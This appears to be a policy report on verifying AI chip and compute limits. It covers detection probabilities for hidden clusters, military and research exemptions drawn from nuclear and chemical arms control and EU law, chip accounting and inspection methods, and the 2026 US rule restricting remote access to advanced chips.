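More checks do not help if they all address the same task. Baker and colleagues argue that a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose inspectors would catch 99% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden sites. A government that wants to cheat will build a hidden site, so its chance of being caught is about 30%. Raising the detection rate for false declarations from 99% to 99.9% would barely change that chance.

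Harack and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining checks on the same task. In compound verification, one check protects another. For example, a chip's secret key is more trustworthy if inspectors have watched the chip since it left the factory, because nobody has had an opportunity to alter it. In parallel verification, each check can expose a violation separately, and the violator must defeat them all. If the checks are independent, the chance of defeating two of them is

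p = p₁ × p₂.

With chances of 20% and 5%, the violator would succeed only 1% of the time.

Take an invented example with three checks, in which a country has an undeclared site with 20,000 H100s. A satellite search has a 40% chance of missing it, custody checks on chips have a 50% chance and a whistleblower programme has a 70% chance. None is very good. If they are independent, all three miss the site with a probability of

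0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14,

so the authority has an 86% chance of finding it.

Now suppose that in one case out of five the government protects the site well enough to defeat every check. It might disguise the building, falsify the chip records and use only trusted staff. To keep the average performance of each check the same, the chances of missing the site in the other four cases must be 25%, 37.5% and 62.5%. The overall chance that all three miss it is then

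0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.375 × 0.625 ≈ 0.25.

The site now escapes detection a quarter of the time instead of a seventh, although each check alone is as effective as before. Adding more checks of the same kind would help very little, because the government would still defeat all of them a fifth of the time, however many there were.

A check that the government cannot influence would be much more valuable. A chipmaker's sales records, held in another country, might be one. If they had a 50% chance of exposing the site whatever the government did at home, they would cut the site's chance of escaping detection from 25% to about 12%. An authority should therefore choose a new check partly for how its failures would differ from those of existing checks, even if another option is more accurate on its own.

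Small size can also weaken several detection methods at once. A site with 1,000 chips has less distinctive cooling, uses less power and needs fewer staff than one with 10,000, so satellite searches, electricity records and informants are all less likely to reveal it. The checks on declared chips, such as inspections, return requests and delay measurements, may all start from the same registry, so an owner who kept a chip out of it would avoid all three.

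### Thresholds smaller than a detectable site

Most proposed limits on clusters are below the size at which remote detection has been shown to work. The table converts these limits to power, assuming one megawatt for every 1,000 H100s. Where a limit is a range, the lower number assumes 8-bit arithmetic and the higher 16-bit.

| Rule or proposal | H100s | Power, megawatts | Compared with the 10-megawatt limit |
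|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 16 | 0.016 | far below |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 50 to 100 | 0.05 to 0.1 | far below |
| Aguirre, licence | 500 to 1,000 | 0.5 to 1 | below |
| US export rules, "supercomputer" | about 1,500 | 1.5 | below |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 5,060 to 10,100 | 5 to 10 | below or about equal |
| US order of 2023, reporting | 50,500 to 101,000 | 50 to 100 | above, unless concealed |
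| Aguirre, ban | 50,600 to 101,000 | 50 to 100 | above, unless concealed |

The draft treaty has the widest gap between its chip threshold and the smallest site that satellites have reliably found. A site could hold 600 times the threshold and still be no larger than that one. A site that size could also break the treaty's training limits quickly. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about three days to complete 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the treaty bans training, and 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the limit in a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

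Remote detection is much better suited to Miotti's and Aguirre's bans on training. The same site would need about eight years to break those bans, but a concealed cluster of 100,000 H100s could break them within a year.

A government enforcing a national reporting law does not need satellites to find a company with 1,000 chips in its own territory, because it can demand sales records, inspect buildings and fine owners who fail to report. A rival government can do none of this without permission. Verifying a low threshold between countries would therefore depend mainly on honest declarations, chipmakers' records and human sources.

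The Diffusion Rule's limits are harder to place in the table because they applied to buyers and countries. If a country had put its full allocation of 50,000 H100s in one 50-megawatt site, satellites would probably have found it, but they would probably have missed the same chips spread across 50 one-megawatt sites. Remote detection is unlikely to find even large numbers of stored chips, which the draft treaty also counts.

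## Exemptions for defence and research, from arms control to AI law

A law that requires owners to declare their AI chips can deliberately leave a gap in the count by exempting some of them, most likely the armed forces, intelligence agencies and researchers. Arms control has dealt with similar exemptions for over fifty years. Nuclear agreements let governments withdraw uranium from inspection for use in submarine reactors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them make small amounts of nerve agent for research and defence. In both cases, governments still have to report most of the exempt material. European laws on AI and data centres, by contrast, mostly exempt military users from reporting altogether.

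### Exempt nuclear material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities. Safeguards are accounting rules and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that material is not going into weapons. The treaty also bans these countries from acquiring nuclear explosives. But it does not ban military uses that involve no explosion, such as a submarine reactor (Mayhew, 2023, *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*).

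The IAEA bases its safeguards agreements on a model text from the early 1970s called INFCIRC/153. Under this text, a government can ask the agency to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium counts for less, depending on its enrichment *e*, the share made up of the isotopes that split most readily:

counted weight = weight × e, if e is 0.2 or more

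counted weight = weight × 5e², if e is below 0.2 but above the natural level.

A country could therefore exempt one kilogram of plutonium, five kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, or 80 kilograms enriched to 5%. Less dangerous materials have larger limits, such as ten tonnes for natural uranium.

The one-kilogram exemption limit applies to the whole country at any one time, so a government cannot raise it by spreading material over many laboratories. The limit is far below the eight kilograms or so of plutonium that the IAEA assumes a first bomb would take. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues instead applies its limit of 16 H100s to each covered chip cluster. A country with 10,000 separate offices, each with 15 H100s, could have 150,000 chips outside the monitoring system as long as nobody linked them.

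Paragraph 14 of the model text covers military uses and sets no maximum quantity. A government that wants to use safeguarded uranium in a submarine must first tell the IAEA about the activity. It must confirm that it has not promised to use that material only for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into nuclear explosives while it is outside safeguards. The government and the agency then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

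While the material is outside safeguards, the government has to keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition, and of any exports. The agency's agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reports, and does not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The IAEA would know how much uranium a navy had withdrawn from safeguards, but not how the reactor worked or where the submarine was.

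According to Mayhew, the IAEA's Director General first proposed requiring the agency's Board of Governors to approve each arrangement. The committee negotiating the text objected that the NPT allowed these military uses, so no member state should be able to block one because it disliked the purpose. The final wording allows but does not require the Director General to consult the Board.

### The talks on submarine fuel

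Nobody yet knows how well paragraph 14 works. By November 2026, no country had concluded an arrangement under it, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia, Brazil and South Korea were in talks with the IAEA.

Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s through AUKUS, its partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2025, Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna told the IAEA's Board that the three countries' agreement allows the other two to transfer nuclear material only after Australia has an arrangement in place.

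The partners set a demanding standard in *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a November 2025 statement from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. They want the IAEA to be able to confirm that nobody has diverted declared material or misused declared facilities, and that Australia has no undeclared material or activities. Inspectors cannot examine a reactor core on patrol, so they would rely heavily on measurements taken before the fuel goes in and after it comes out. This is why the talks have covered the "material balance area", a defined space in which inspectors account for everything that enters and leaves. The talks were still going on in June 2026.

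Brazil is building its own submarine, whose reactor will run on low-enriched uranium. Brazil's safeguards agreement refers to "special procedures" for naval fuel, and Brazil (2022) presents these as an adapted form of verification instead of a suspension. A joint Brazilian and Argentine agency would keep records of the fuel's total quantity and composition. Spent fuel would return to normal safeguards when it went into long-term dry storage. Brazil wants the procedures to protect sensitive details of the submarine's technology and operations while letting the IAEA conclude that no material has gone missing.

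Brazil sent the IAEA its first proposal in May 2022. By November 2025, technical discussions had sped up and the agency was regularly verifying design information, according to the *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025). A year later, the two sides still had no arrangement. Negotiators of a chip treaty should expect similar delays if they put off the details of a military exemption until somebody wants to use it.

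Governments also disagree about who should decide how the IAEA monitors submarine fuel. China's ambassador argued in November 2026 that the Board and all member states should settle the arrangements for South Korea, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. The British government defended confidential talks between the agency and each country in the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), and denied that anyone would bypass the Board.

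Mayhew's account of the drafting supports the American and British position on who may negotiate. But China's point about the stakes is reasonable, because the first arrangement will influence all later ones, as InDepthNews and Mayhew also note. The Director General has said that he will send finished arrangements to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board could reject one.

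### One tonne of the most dangerous chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike paragraph 14, sets a fixed limit. Its Schedule 1 lists the chemicals it controls most tightly, including sarin and mustard gas. Member countries may keep these only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Protective work includes testing gas masks and developing antidotes.

According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a country may have no more than one tonne of the chemicals in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in any year. Most of the places that make them have smaller limits.

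| Where production takes place | Purposes | Limit per year | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | all four | the national tonne | yes |
| One other facility | protective | 10 kg | yes |
| Other approved facilities | research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | yes |
| Laboratories | research, medical, pharmaceutical | under 100 g each | no |

The rules also bar the small-scale facility from having production lines set up for continuous operation and limit each reaction vessel to 100 litres. A government that wanted to make tonnes of nerve agent there would have to rebuild the plant, which inspectors could notice.

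Before the facility opens, the government has to give the facility's precise location, a list of its equipment and detailed diagrams. Each year it then declares how much of every chemical the facility made and used, and for what purpose, along with the largest amount stored at any time and the amount left at the end of the year. Inspectors visit and install monitoring instruments. At the other declared facilities, they also check that the quantities are consistent with the stated purpose, so a government has to justify its need as well as report its stock.

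These rules require more disclosure of military work than of civilian research. A small university laboratory can make a few grams of a Schedule 1 chemical without declaring it, but a laboratory doing protective work cannot. Governments must also specifically identify the separate facility for protective work and describe its production methods.

The undeclared laboratories leave a small gap. A hundred of them, each making 90 grams a year, would produce nine kilograms. This counts towards the one-tonne national limit, but inspectors cannot total it because the laboratories do not report it. The gap is tolerable because it would take more than 10,000 such laboratories to make a tonne in a year.

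The chemical convention's limits bind every member, including the United States and China. The NPT requires safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons, so neither country has a duty under it to account for its military material. Since American and Chinese companies own most of the AI chips whose owners Epoch could identify, a chip treaty would need to follow the chemical model and bind every member.

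### Exemptions in European law

The EU AI Act exempts activities according to their purpose and sets no limits on quantity. Article 2 excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including private contractors. The Act covers systems that also have a civilian use.

The same article excludes systems and models that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act also does not cover most research and testing before a product reaches the market, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions.

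The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has similar exemptions. It does not cover matters of national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that they still follow international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

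Neither text regulates chip holdings, but drafters of a chip registry might copy the wording, and it would fit chips badly. An AI system built to guide missiles has a fairly stable purpose, while the same chip can simulate a missile and train a chatbot on the same day. If the exemption covered only chips used exclusively for military work, an inspector could check whether it applied only by learning everything the chips were used for, which is the information the exemption protects.

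An exemption for research would be even harder to limit, because training a new and more powerful model is research by any ordinary definition. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by allowing undeclared research only below 100 grams.

EU energy law has come closer to a register of large computing sites. Article 12 of the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centres whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Each year, their operators must report details such as location, floor area, installed power, energy use and water use. Data centres that are used, or provide services, exclusively for defence and civil protection are exempt.

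NVIDIA rates its server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so about 49 servers, or roughly 390 chips, would reach 500 kilowatts. Using Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of one megawatt per 1,000 H100s, it would take 500 chips. The 500-kilowatt threshold thus corresponds to around 400 to 500 H100s, about 25 to 30 times the limit in the draft treaty.

This duty applies to sites well below 10 megawatts, the size at which satellites have reliably found data centres. It does not require operators to report the number or type of their chips, and a warehouse of boxed chips has no installed computing power to report. But an investigator who found a building in Germany with a steady load of two megawatts could check whether anyone had reported it. If nobody had, it might be a factory, an exempt military data centre or a data centre that its operator had unlawfully failed to report. The exemption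 would make such investigations harder at small sites, where satellite images are least useful.

### What governments are known to have

Governments publish figures for many of their scientific computers, including some that serve defence. The best-known example is El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the US nuclear security agency uses to simulate nuclear weapons. The laboratory says the machine has 44,544 AMD MI300A processors. AMD lists the MI300A at about 981 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, almost the same as an H100, so El Capitan can do roughly as much 16-bit arithmetic as 44,000 H100s.

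That is more than 2,700 times the limit in the draft treaty, but it is still too small to meet the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second in the US order of 2023. Even with 8-bit numbers, its theoretical peak is about 8.7 × 10^19, which is 13% below the threshold.

Larger government projects are for research. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced plans for Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, or around 250,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's conversion. The French defence ministry chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange in 2024 to build a classified AI supercomputer near Paris. EU law does not require the operator to report that supercomputer, however large it becomes, if it does only military work.

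Armed forces also rent computing power. In December 2022 the US Defense Department awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, for work up to the top secret level. The companies can own the chips that serve such contracts, so Epoch's totals for the hyperscalers may already include them. A registry of chip owners would also include them, unless it exempted chips with military users.

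No comparable public figures exist for intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think governments probably do not run large secret AI facilities yet, but could build them as they recognise how important advanced AI might be. If this is right, negotiators would find it easier to include military chips in a count now than after several governments had built secret sites.

The draft treaty does not exempt military clusters. An army's chips would be on the register like a company's, although inspectors might have less physical access to them.

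### How an exemption changes the arithmetic

The IAEA's accounting method can show what an authority loses when exempt chips are not on the register. For each material balance area, its inspectors calculate how much material is unaccounted for over a period, and state how accurate the result is. The equivalent for chips would be

produced = declared + exempt + scrapped + unexplained.

For a single country, "produced" means all the chips supplied to it from home or abroad, minus those that have left. In a hypothetical example, manufacturers' records show that a country has received one million H100s. Owners have declared 850,000, and inspectors have confirmed that 50,000 were scrapped. The defence ministry says the remaining 100,000 are exempt.

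| Invented example, H100s | Ministry reports nothing | Inspectors count the exempt chips |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Declared | 850,000 | 850,000 |
| Scrapped | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Exempt | unknown | 60,000 |
| Unexplained | unknown | 40,000 |
| Exempt and unexplained together | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose the ministry had 100,000 exempt chips in its own data centres and moved 40,000 of them to a forbidden training project. The exempt stock would fall by 40,000 and the unexplained stock would rise by the same number. If the ministry reports nothing, inspectors know only the total, which is still 100,000. An unreported exempt stock can therefore hide a diversion of any size, up to the whole stock.

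Diverting 40,000 chips would be serious because, at 40% utilisation, they would reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in less than 18 hours and 10^26 FLOP in about 73 days.

A report from the ministry would be of limited help, because the ministry could report 100,000 exempt chips and the accounts would balance. Inspectors would discover that 40,000 were missing only if they could count the rest. But the report would commit the ministry to a figure, which other governments could compare with its purchases, its electricity supply and their own intelligence.

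The balance also depends on the production figure. If the manufacturers' records could be off by 2%, the country might have received up to 20,000 more or fewer chips than recorded, and the unexplained stock would be anywhere from 20,000 to 60,000 chips. Inspectors could reduce this error by matching serial numbers, which is easier than measuring uranium in powders and liquids because chips come in whole units.

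Transfers make the problem grow over time. Suppose a company with declared chips sells 20,000 of them to the ministry. The company records the sale and its declared total falls, but if nobody can count the exempt stock, nobody can confirm that all 20,000 arrived. The company might have delivered 5,000 and sent the other 15,000 to a hidden site. If it made the same sale every year for five years, 100,000 chips would leave the declared stock with no check on where they went.

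Chips can also return from exempt use, and a registry would have to cover them again, as safeguards do with returned uranium. But if a defence ministry returned 12,000 old chips, an inspector would not know whether 12,000 or 20,000 should have come back unless someone had counted them when they entered exempt use. The ministry could say that any missing chips had failed and that it had destroyed them for security reasons. The claim would be plausible, since military organisations do destroy sensitive equipment, but impossible to check.

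### The case for secrecy

Security services have good reasons not to publish an inventory of their chips. The number and type would help a rival estimate how many intercepted messages an agency could analyse, or how detailed its weapons simulations could be. A sudden purchase could reveal a new programme, and disclosing the chips' location could expose them to sabotage or missile attack. Inspectors could be spies, or could unknowingly carry tampered-with equipment.

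Harack and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which a government may believe that showing it is keeping an agreement makes it less secure. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, and that future treaties might have to regulate even those uses. Verification would then have to work without exposing secrets.

Supporters of verification reply that a government can reveal how many chips it has without revealing what they do. Paragraph 14 already makes that distinction for submarine fuel. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires much more, including building diagrams, and its members accepted this for facilities that help protect their own troops. A government could also report one national total for its exempt chips, perhaps after a six-month delay, without giving addresses.

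This reply is stronger for a total than for inspections, because a total would be of limited use to an enemy planning an attack, while inspectors counting the chips would have to enter the building. Secrecy also has a drawback for the government that wants it. If one country is allowed to keep an uncounted military stock, its rivals may do the same, and each will probably assume that the others have more than they do.

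### Counting, caps, seals and managed access

Treaty drafters have at least four ways to limit the damage an exemption does, and they could combine these because each addresses a different issue.

| Remedy | Closest precedent | What inspectors would learn | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips but do not inspect their use | paragraph 14 | size of the exempt stock | forbidden training on exempt chips |
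| Cap the exempt quantity | Chemical Weapons Convention | whether the stock is within the limit, if they can count it | forbidden training, but more slowly |
| Seal idle chips | IAEA seals | whether anyone has removed stored chips | fast withdrawal once someone breaks a seal |
| Managed access | chemical challenge inspections | answers to agreed questions | concealment in areas that stay closed |

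Counting the chips would solve the accounting problem in the example, since inspectors would find 60,000 where the ministry had claimed 100,000, but they still wouldn't know what the 60,000 were being used for. This matters more for chips than for uranium. Someone would have to remove and process the uranium in a working submarine reactor to make a weapon, while switching a chip to another use takes only a change of software. At 40% utilisation, 60,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 49 days.

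A cap would limit that risk, but it is realistic only alongside a fairly permissive training limit. One H100 at 40% utilisation completes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If the training limit were 10^24 FLOP, the cap would have to be about 80 H100s to keep exempt chips from reaching that limit within a year. No major military would accept that, and El Capitan alone has about 550 times as much capacity. If the training limit were 10^27 FLOP, as Miotti and Aguirre propose, the cap could be about 80,000 H100s, which would leave room for El Capitan.

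A cap on exempt chips would need to apply to the whole country, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals does. If each agency had its own allowance, a government could raise its total by creating more agencies.

Seals suit chips that an owner wants to keep in reserve, because idle chips have no operations to keep secret. INFCIRC/153 treats containment and surveillance as complements to accounting, and the same methods would work in a warehouse. An inspector would count the boxes, test a sample of the chips and close the storage area with a numbered seal that shows damage if anyone opens it. On later visits, the inspector would check the seal instead of counting again.

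Sealing would help most with stored chips that satellites and power meters cannot find, if the owner declares them. A government could still break the seal and use the chips, but it would have to install them first, and a remote camera or an electronic seal could alert inspectors on the first day. Installation would take much less time if an empty data centre were ready nearby, so inspectors should also ask where the chips would go.

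Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets. INFCIRC/153 contains a mild form of it, in which a government can ask the IAEA to read sensitive design documents on the government's own premises so that no copy has to leave the country. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further in its rules for challenge inspections, which one member can request at short notice if it suspects another of a violation. The inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in some other way.

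In a military data centre, staff could cover screens and cables, then let inspectors choose racks at random and test the chips in them. Suppose a hall has 1,000 racks and 10% contain empty cases or replicas. If inspectors open 20 racks, the chance of finding at least one of these is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

The inspectors would not need to see any data, and they would leave their electronic devices outside. The staff would have to supply the test equipment or let the inspectors' equipment stay at the site afterwards, since neither side would trust a device that the other could alter or take home.

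None of this would show whether the chips had trained a forbidden model. Harack and colleagues describe a possible solution in which countries would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and jointly create another data centre that each had checked and trusted. Computers there could analyse evidence about the work done elsewhere and report whether it had followed the rules, while keeping the content private. Until such a system exists, if a government exempts military chips from checks on their use, other countries have to trust that it is following the rules.

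Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If an air force put its chips in a separate building, inspectors could visit them without passing aircraft or command rooms. Separation is much cheaper to arrange before construction than after.

Chips inside weapons would still be hard to verify. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to be limited even after five years of work, partly because the devices move around and governments guard them closely. A treaty could count those chips before installation and again after removal, as inspectors hope to do with submarine fuel. But a drone's chips may be destroyed on its mission, so the treaty would also have to limit how many chips a government could declare lost in combat.

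## Rules on rented computing power and chip declarations, November and December 2026

In 2023 a commenter warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese companies could rent abroad the computing power they were not allowed to buy. BIS acted on this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, before the agency had considered public comments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries.

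The rental trade had grown alongside the export controls. As BIS tightened them, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover cloud computing capacity, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. BIS reasoned that a company renting out its computers ships nothing to the user. So a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could apparently use one lawfully in Malaysia.

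The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. A recent executive order tells agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

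The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. This removes the annual allowance for small orders and the programme for approved data-centre operators.

### Twelve million TPP

The licence requirement applies when a supplier knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for a company from a listed country. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

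One H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3 chips.

A data centre can provide at most 758 H100s or H200s without exceeding the threshold. The maximum is about 2,400 for the older A100, and about 330 for the accelerators in NVIDIA's GB200 system if each is 2.3 times as fast as an H100.

BIS now counts the computing capacity that certain customers can use. This part of the rule covers a data centre with 800 H100s if a single Chinese company rents them all, but not one with 100,000 H100s and no customers from listed countries.

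Because TPP measures capacity, the threshold doesn't reflect how long a customer uses the chips. If the rule has no minimum rental period, a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for five hours would exceed the threshold, while one that rents 700 all year would not, despite getting about 1,500 times as many chip-hours.

BIS wants to keep listed-country companies from using enough computing power to train or run advanced models. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold does hinder the largest training runs. But a company just below the threshold could still train a fairly capable model, since 758 H100s could complete the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about four months.

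### One site, linked sites and separate sites

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers". Suppose a Chinese company rents H100s from one operator.

| Arrangement | H100s rented | Aggregate TPP counted | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 700 | 11.1 million | no |
| One site | 800 | 12.7 million | yes |
| Two linked sites, 400 at each | 800 | 12.7 million | yes |
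| Two unlinked sites, 400 at each | 800 | 6.3 million at each site | no |

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked data centres as separate sites whose physical or digital network links let them operate as a single pooled resource. The US order of 2023 used a network speed to decide which machines belonged together, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses 25 gigabits per second. BIS's test depends instead on what the sites do together. This suits cloud computing better, because a fast cable between two buildings is weak evidence that one customer can use both. But the test is harder to check from outside, since an operator can pool or separate two sites by changing software.

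The definition matters a great deal to cloud companies, but lawyers have summarised it differently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked sites as those that share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data as a unified whole, while Katten's summary uses *or* instead of *and*. Many operators copy data between sites to protect customers from losing it in a fire or power failure. If replication alone were enough, such sites might count as linked even if no job ever ran across them. The phrase "as a unified whole" suggests a narrower reading.

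It is also unclear whether the capacity rented by several customers is added together. Two unrelated Chinese companies might each rent 500 H100s at the same site. Together they would have 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold, but each would have only 7.9 million. In its explanation, BIS refers to computing power provided to or for "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight refer to companies or entities in the plural. To be safe, an operator would have to add up the capacity of every customer from a listed country.

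Renting from unrelated operators creates a different problem. If a company rented 700 H100s from each of three operators, it would have 2,100 in all, but no operator would have provided more than 11.1 million TPP, assuming their sites were not linked, and none would know the company's total. The three separate groups would be less useful than a single group of 2,100 for one large training run, but just as useful for running finished models.

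### Computing power "for an entity"

The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a listed-country company, and BIS reads "for" broadly. According to Holland & Knight, it includes renting chips to a customer from an unlisted country who trains models for such a company, takes part in training them or provides it with models. If a Singaporean developer rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and supplied the resulting model to a Chinese retailer, the chips could count even though the retailer never used them.

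That reading addresses a gap, since a company could otherwise have hired someone else to do its training. But it makes the threshold much harder to apply. The data centre has to know what its customers do with their models after the models leave the data centre, and a developer may sell the same model to buyers in fifty countries.

BIS used the same phrase to reinterpret an older control. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. BIS now maintains that this requirement has always covered shipments to other countries if such a company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the only or main remote user of the data centre (the main user being one with more than 50% of the total computing power).

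The older control therefore depends on a customer's share of the data centre, and the new one depends on the amount. Each example below assumes one Chinese customer.

| H100s in the data centre | Used by the customer | Share | TPP used | Older control | New control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 510 | 51% | 8.1 million | yes | no |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | no | yes |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 23.7 million | yes | yes |

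A small data centre can therefore need a licence even if it is well below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. An operator who checked only that threshold would miss the requirement.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments significant but contestable. The National Law Review's article describes the prohibition as retroactive. The 2023 text did not expressly mention computing services, and BIS had told companies for years that such services were outside its rules, so they had good reason to believe it. BIS nonetheless advises companies to voluntarily disclose any violations of the older control as BIS now interprets it.

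### What suppliers have to know

A supplier needs a licence under the new control only if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that a use is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, so a supplier may need a licence even without proof.

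Before shipping, the supplier has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies from listed countries own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. According to Katten, the supplier can still ship if it resolves the doubt first. If the data centre refuses to name its customers, the supplier has to find other evidence or apply for a licence, even though the refusal doesn't prove that any of them are Chinese.

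The presumption removes suppliers' reason not to ask and gives them a reason to prefer data centres that keep good records. But a data centre may not know who its users are, especially if it rents to resellers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to learn about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information.

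The duty also continues after delivery. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use will require BIS's authorisation. If a data centre in Germany installs 5,000 H100s for local customers and two years later offers 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a transfer, even though the chips have not moved. This applies even if the data centre has changed owners since the original sale. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server, since the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

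Suppliers must be able to produce their customer information, but that is different from declaring it regularly. A data centre that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company does not appear to have to report the rental to BIS. BIS would have to ask about it or find it in the supplier's records.

### Ninety days for existing arrangements

Data centres that were providing more than 12 million TPP to listed-country companies before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, which is 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this threat because it has little direct control over chips that a foreign company already owns, but can more easily stop that company from getting new ones.

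Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. A contract signed in October for chips due to start running in January could be a borderline case, because the operator had promised the computing power but was not yet providing it. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says it is also unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence when the period ends. BIS will decide applications case by case, and the factors it will consider are unsettled.

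A data centre whose main user is a Chinese company would have to describe that arrangement in its application, and BIS may regard the arrangement as a violation going back years. If the data centre did not apply, it could lose access to American chips.

### An exemption for recommender systems

The rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. Typical examples are the systems an online shop uses to suggest shoes or a video service uses to choose the next clip. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

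This exemption depends on how the chips are used, so it has the same weakness as an exemption for military work. To confirm that it applies, somebody has to know about everything the chips do. The law firms also mention no maximum quantity in their accounts.

Suppose a Chinese shopping company rents 5,000 H100s for recommendations and uses them for something else during one tenth of the year. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the chips could complete about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, twice the total used to train DeepSeek-V3. The data centre's electricity use might hardly change.

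BIS does at least require the supplier to report specified information, including the customer's name, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks the supplier has carried out. BIS would therefore know roughly how much computing power customers had under the exemption, and could single out those whose recommender systems seemed too large for their business. The European exemptions for military data centres provide less information.

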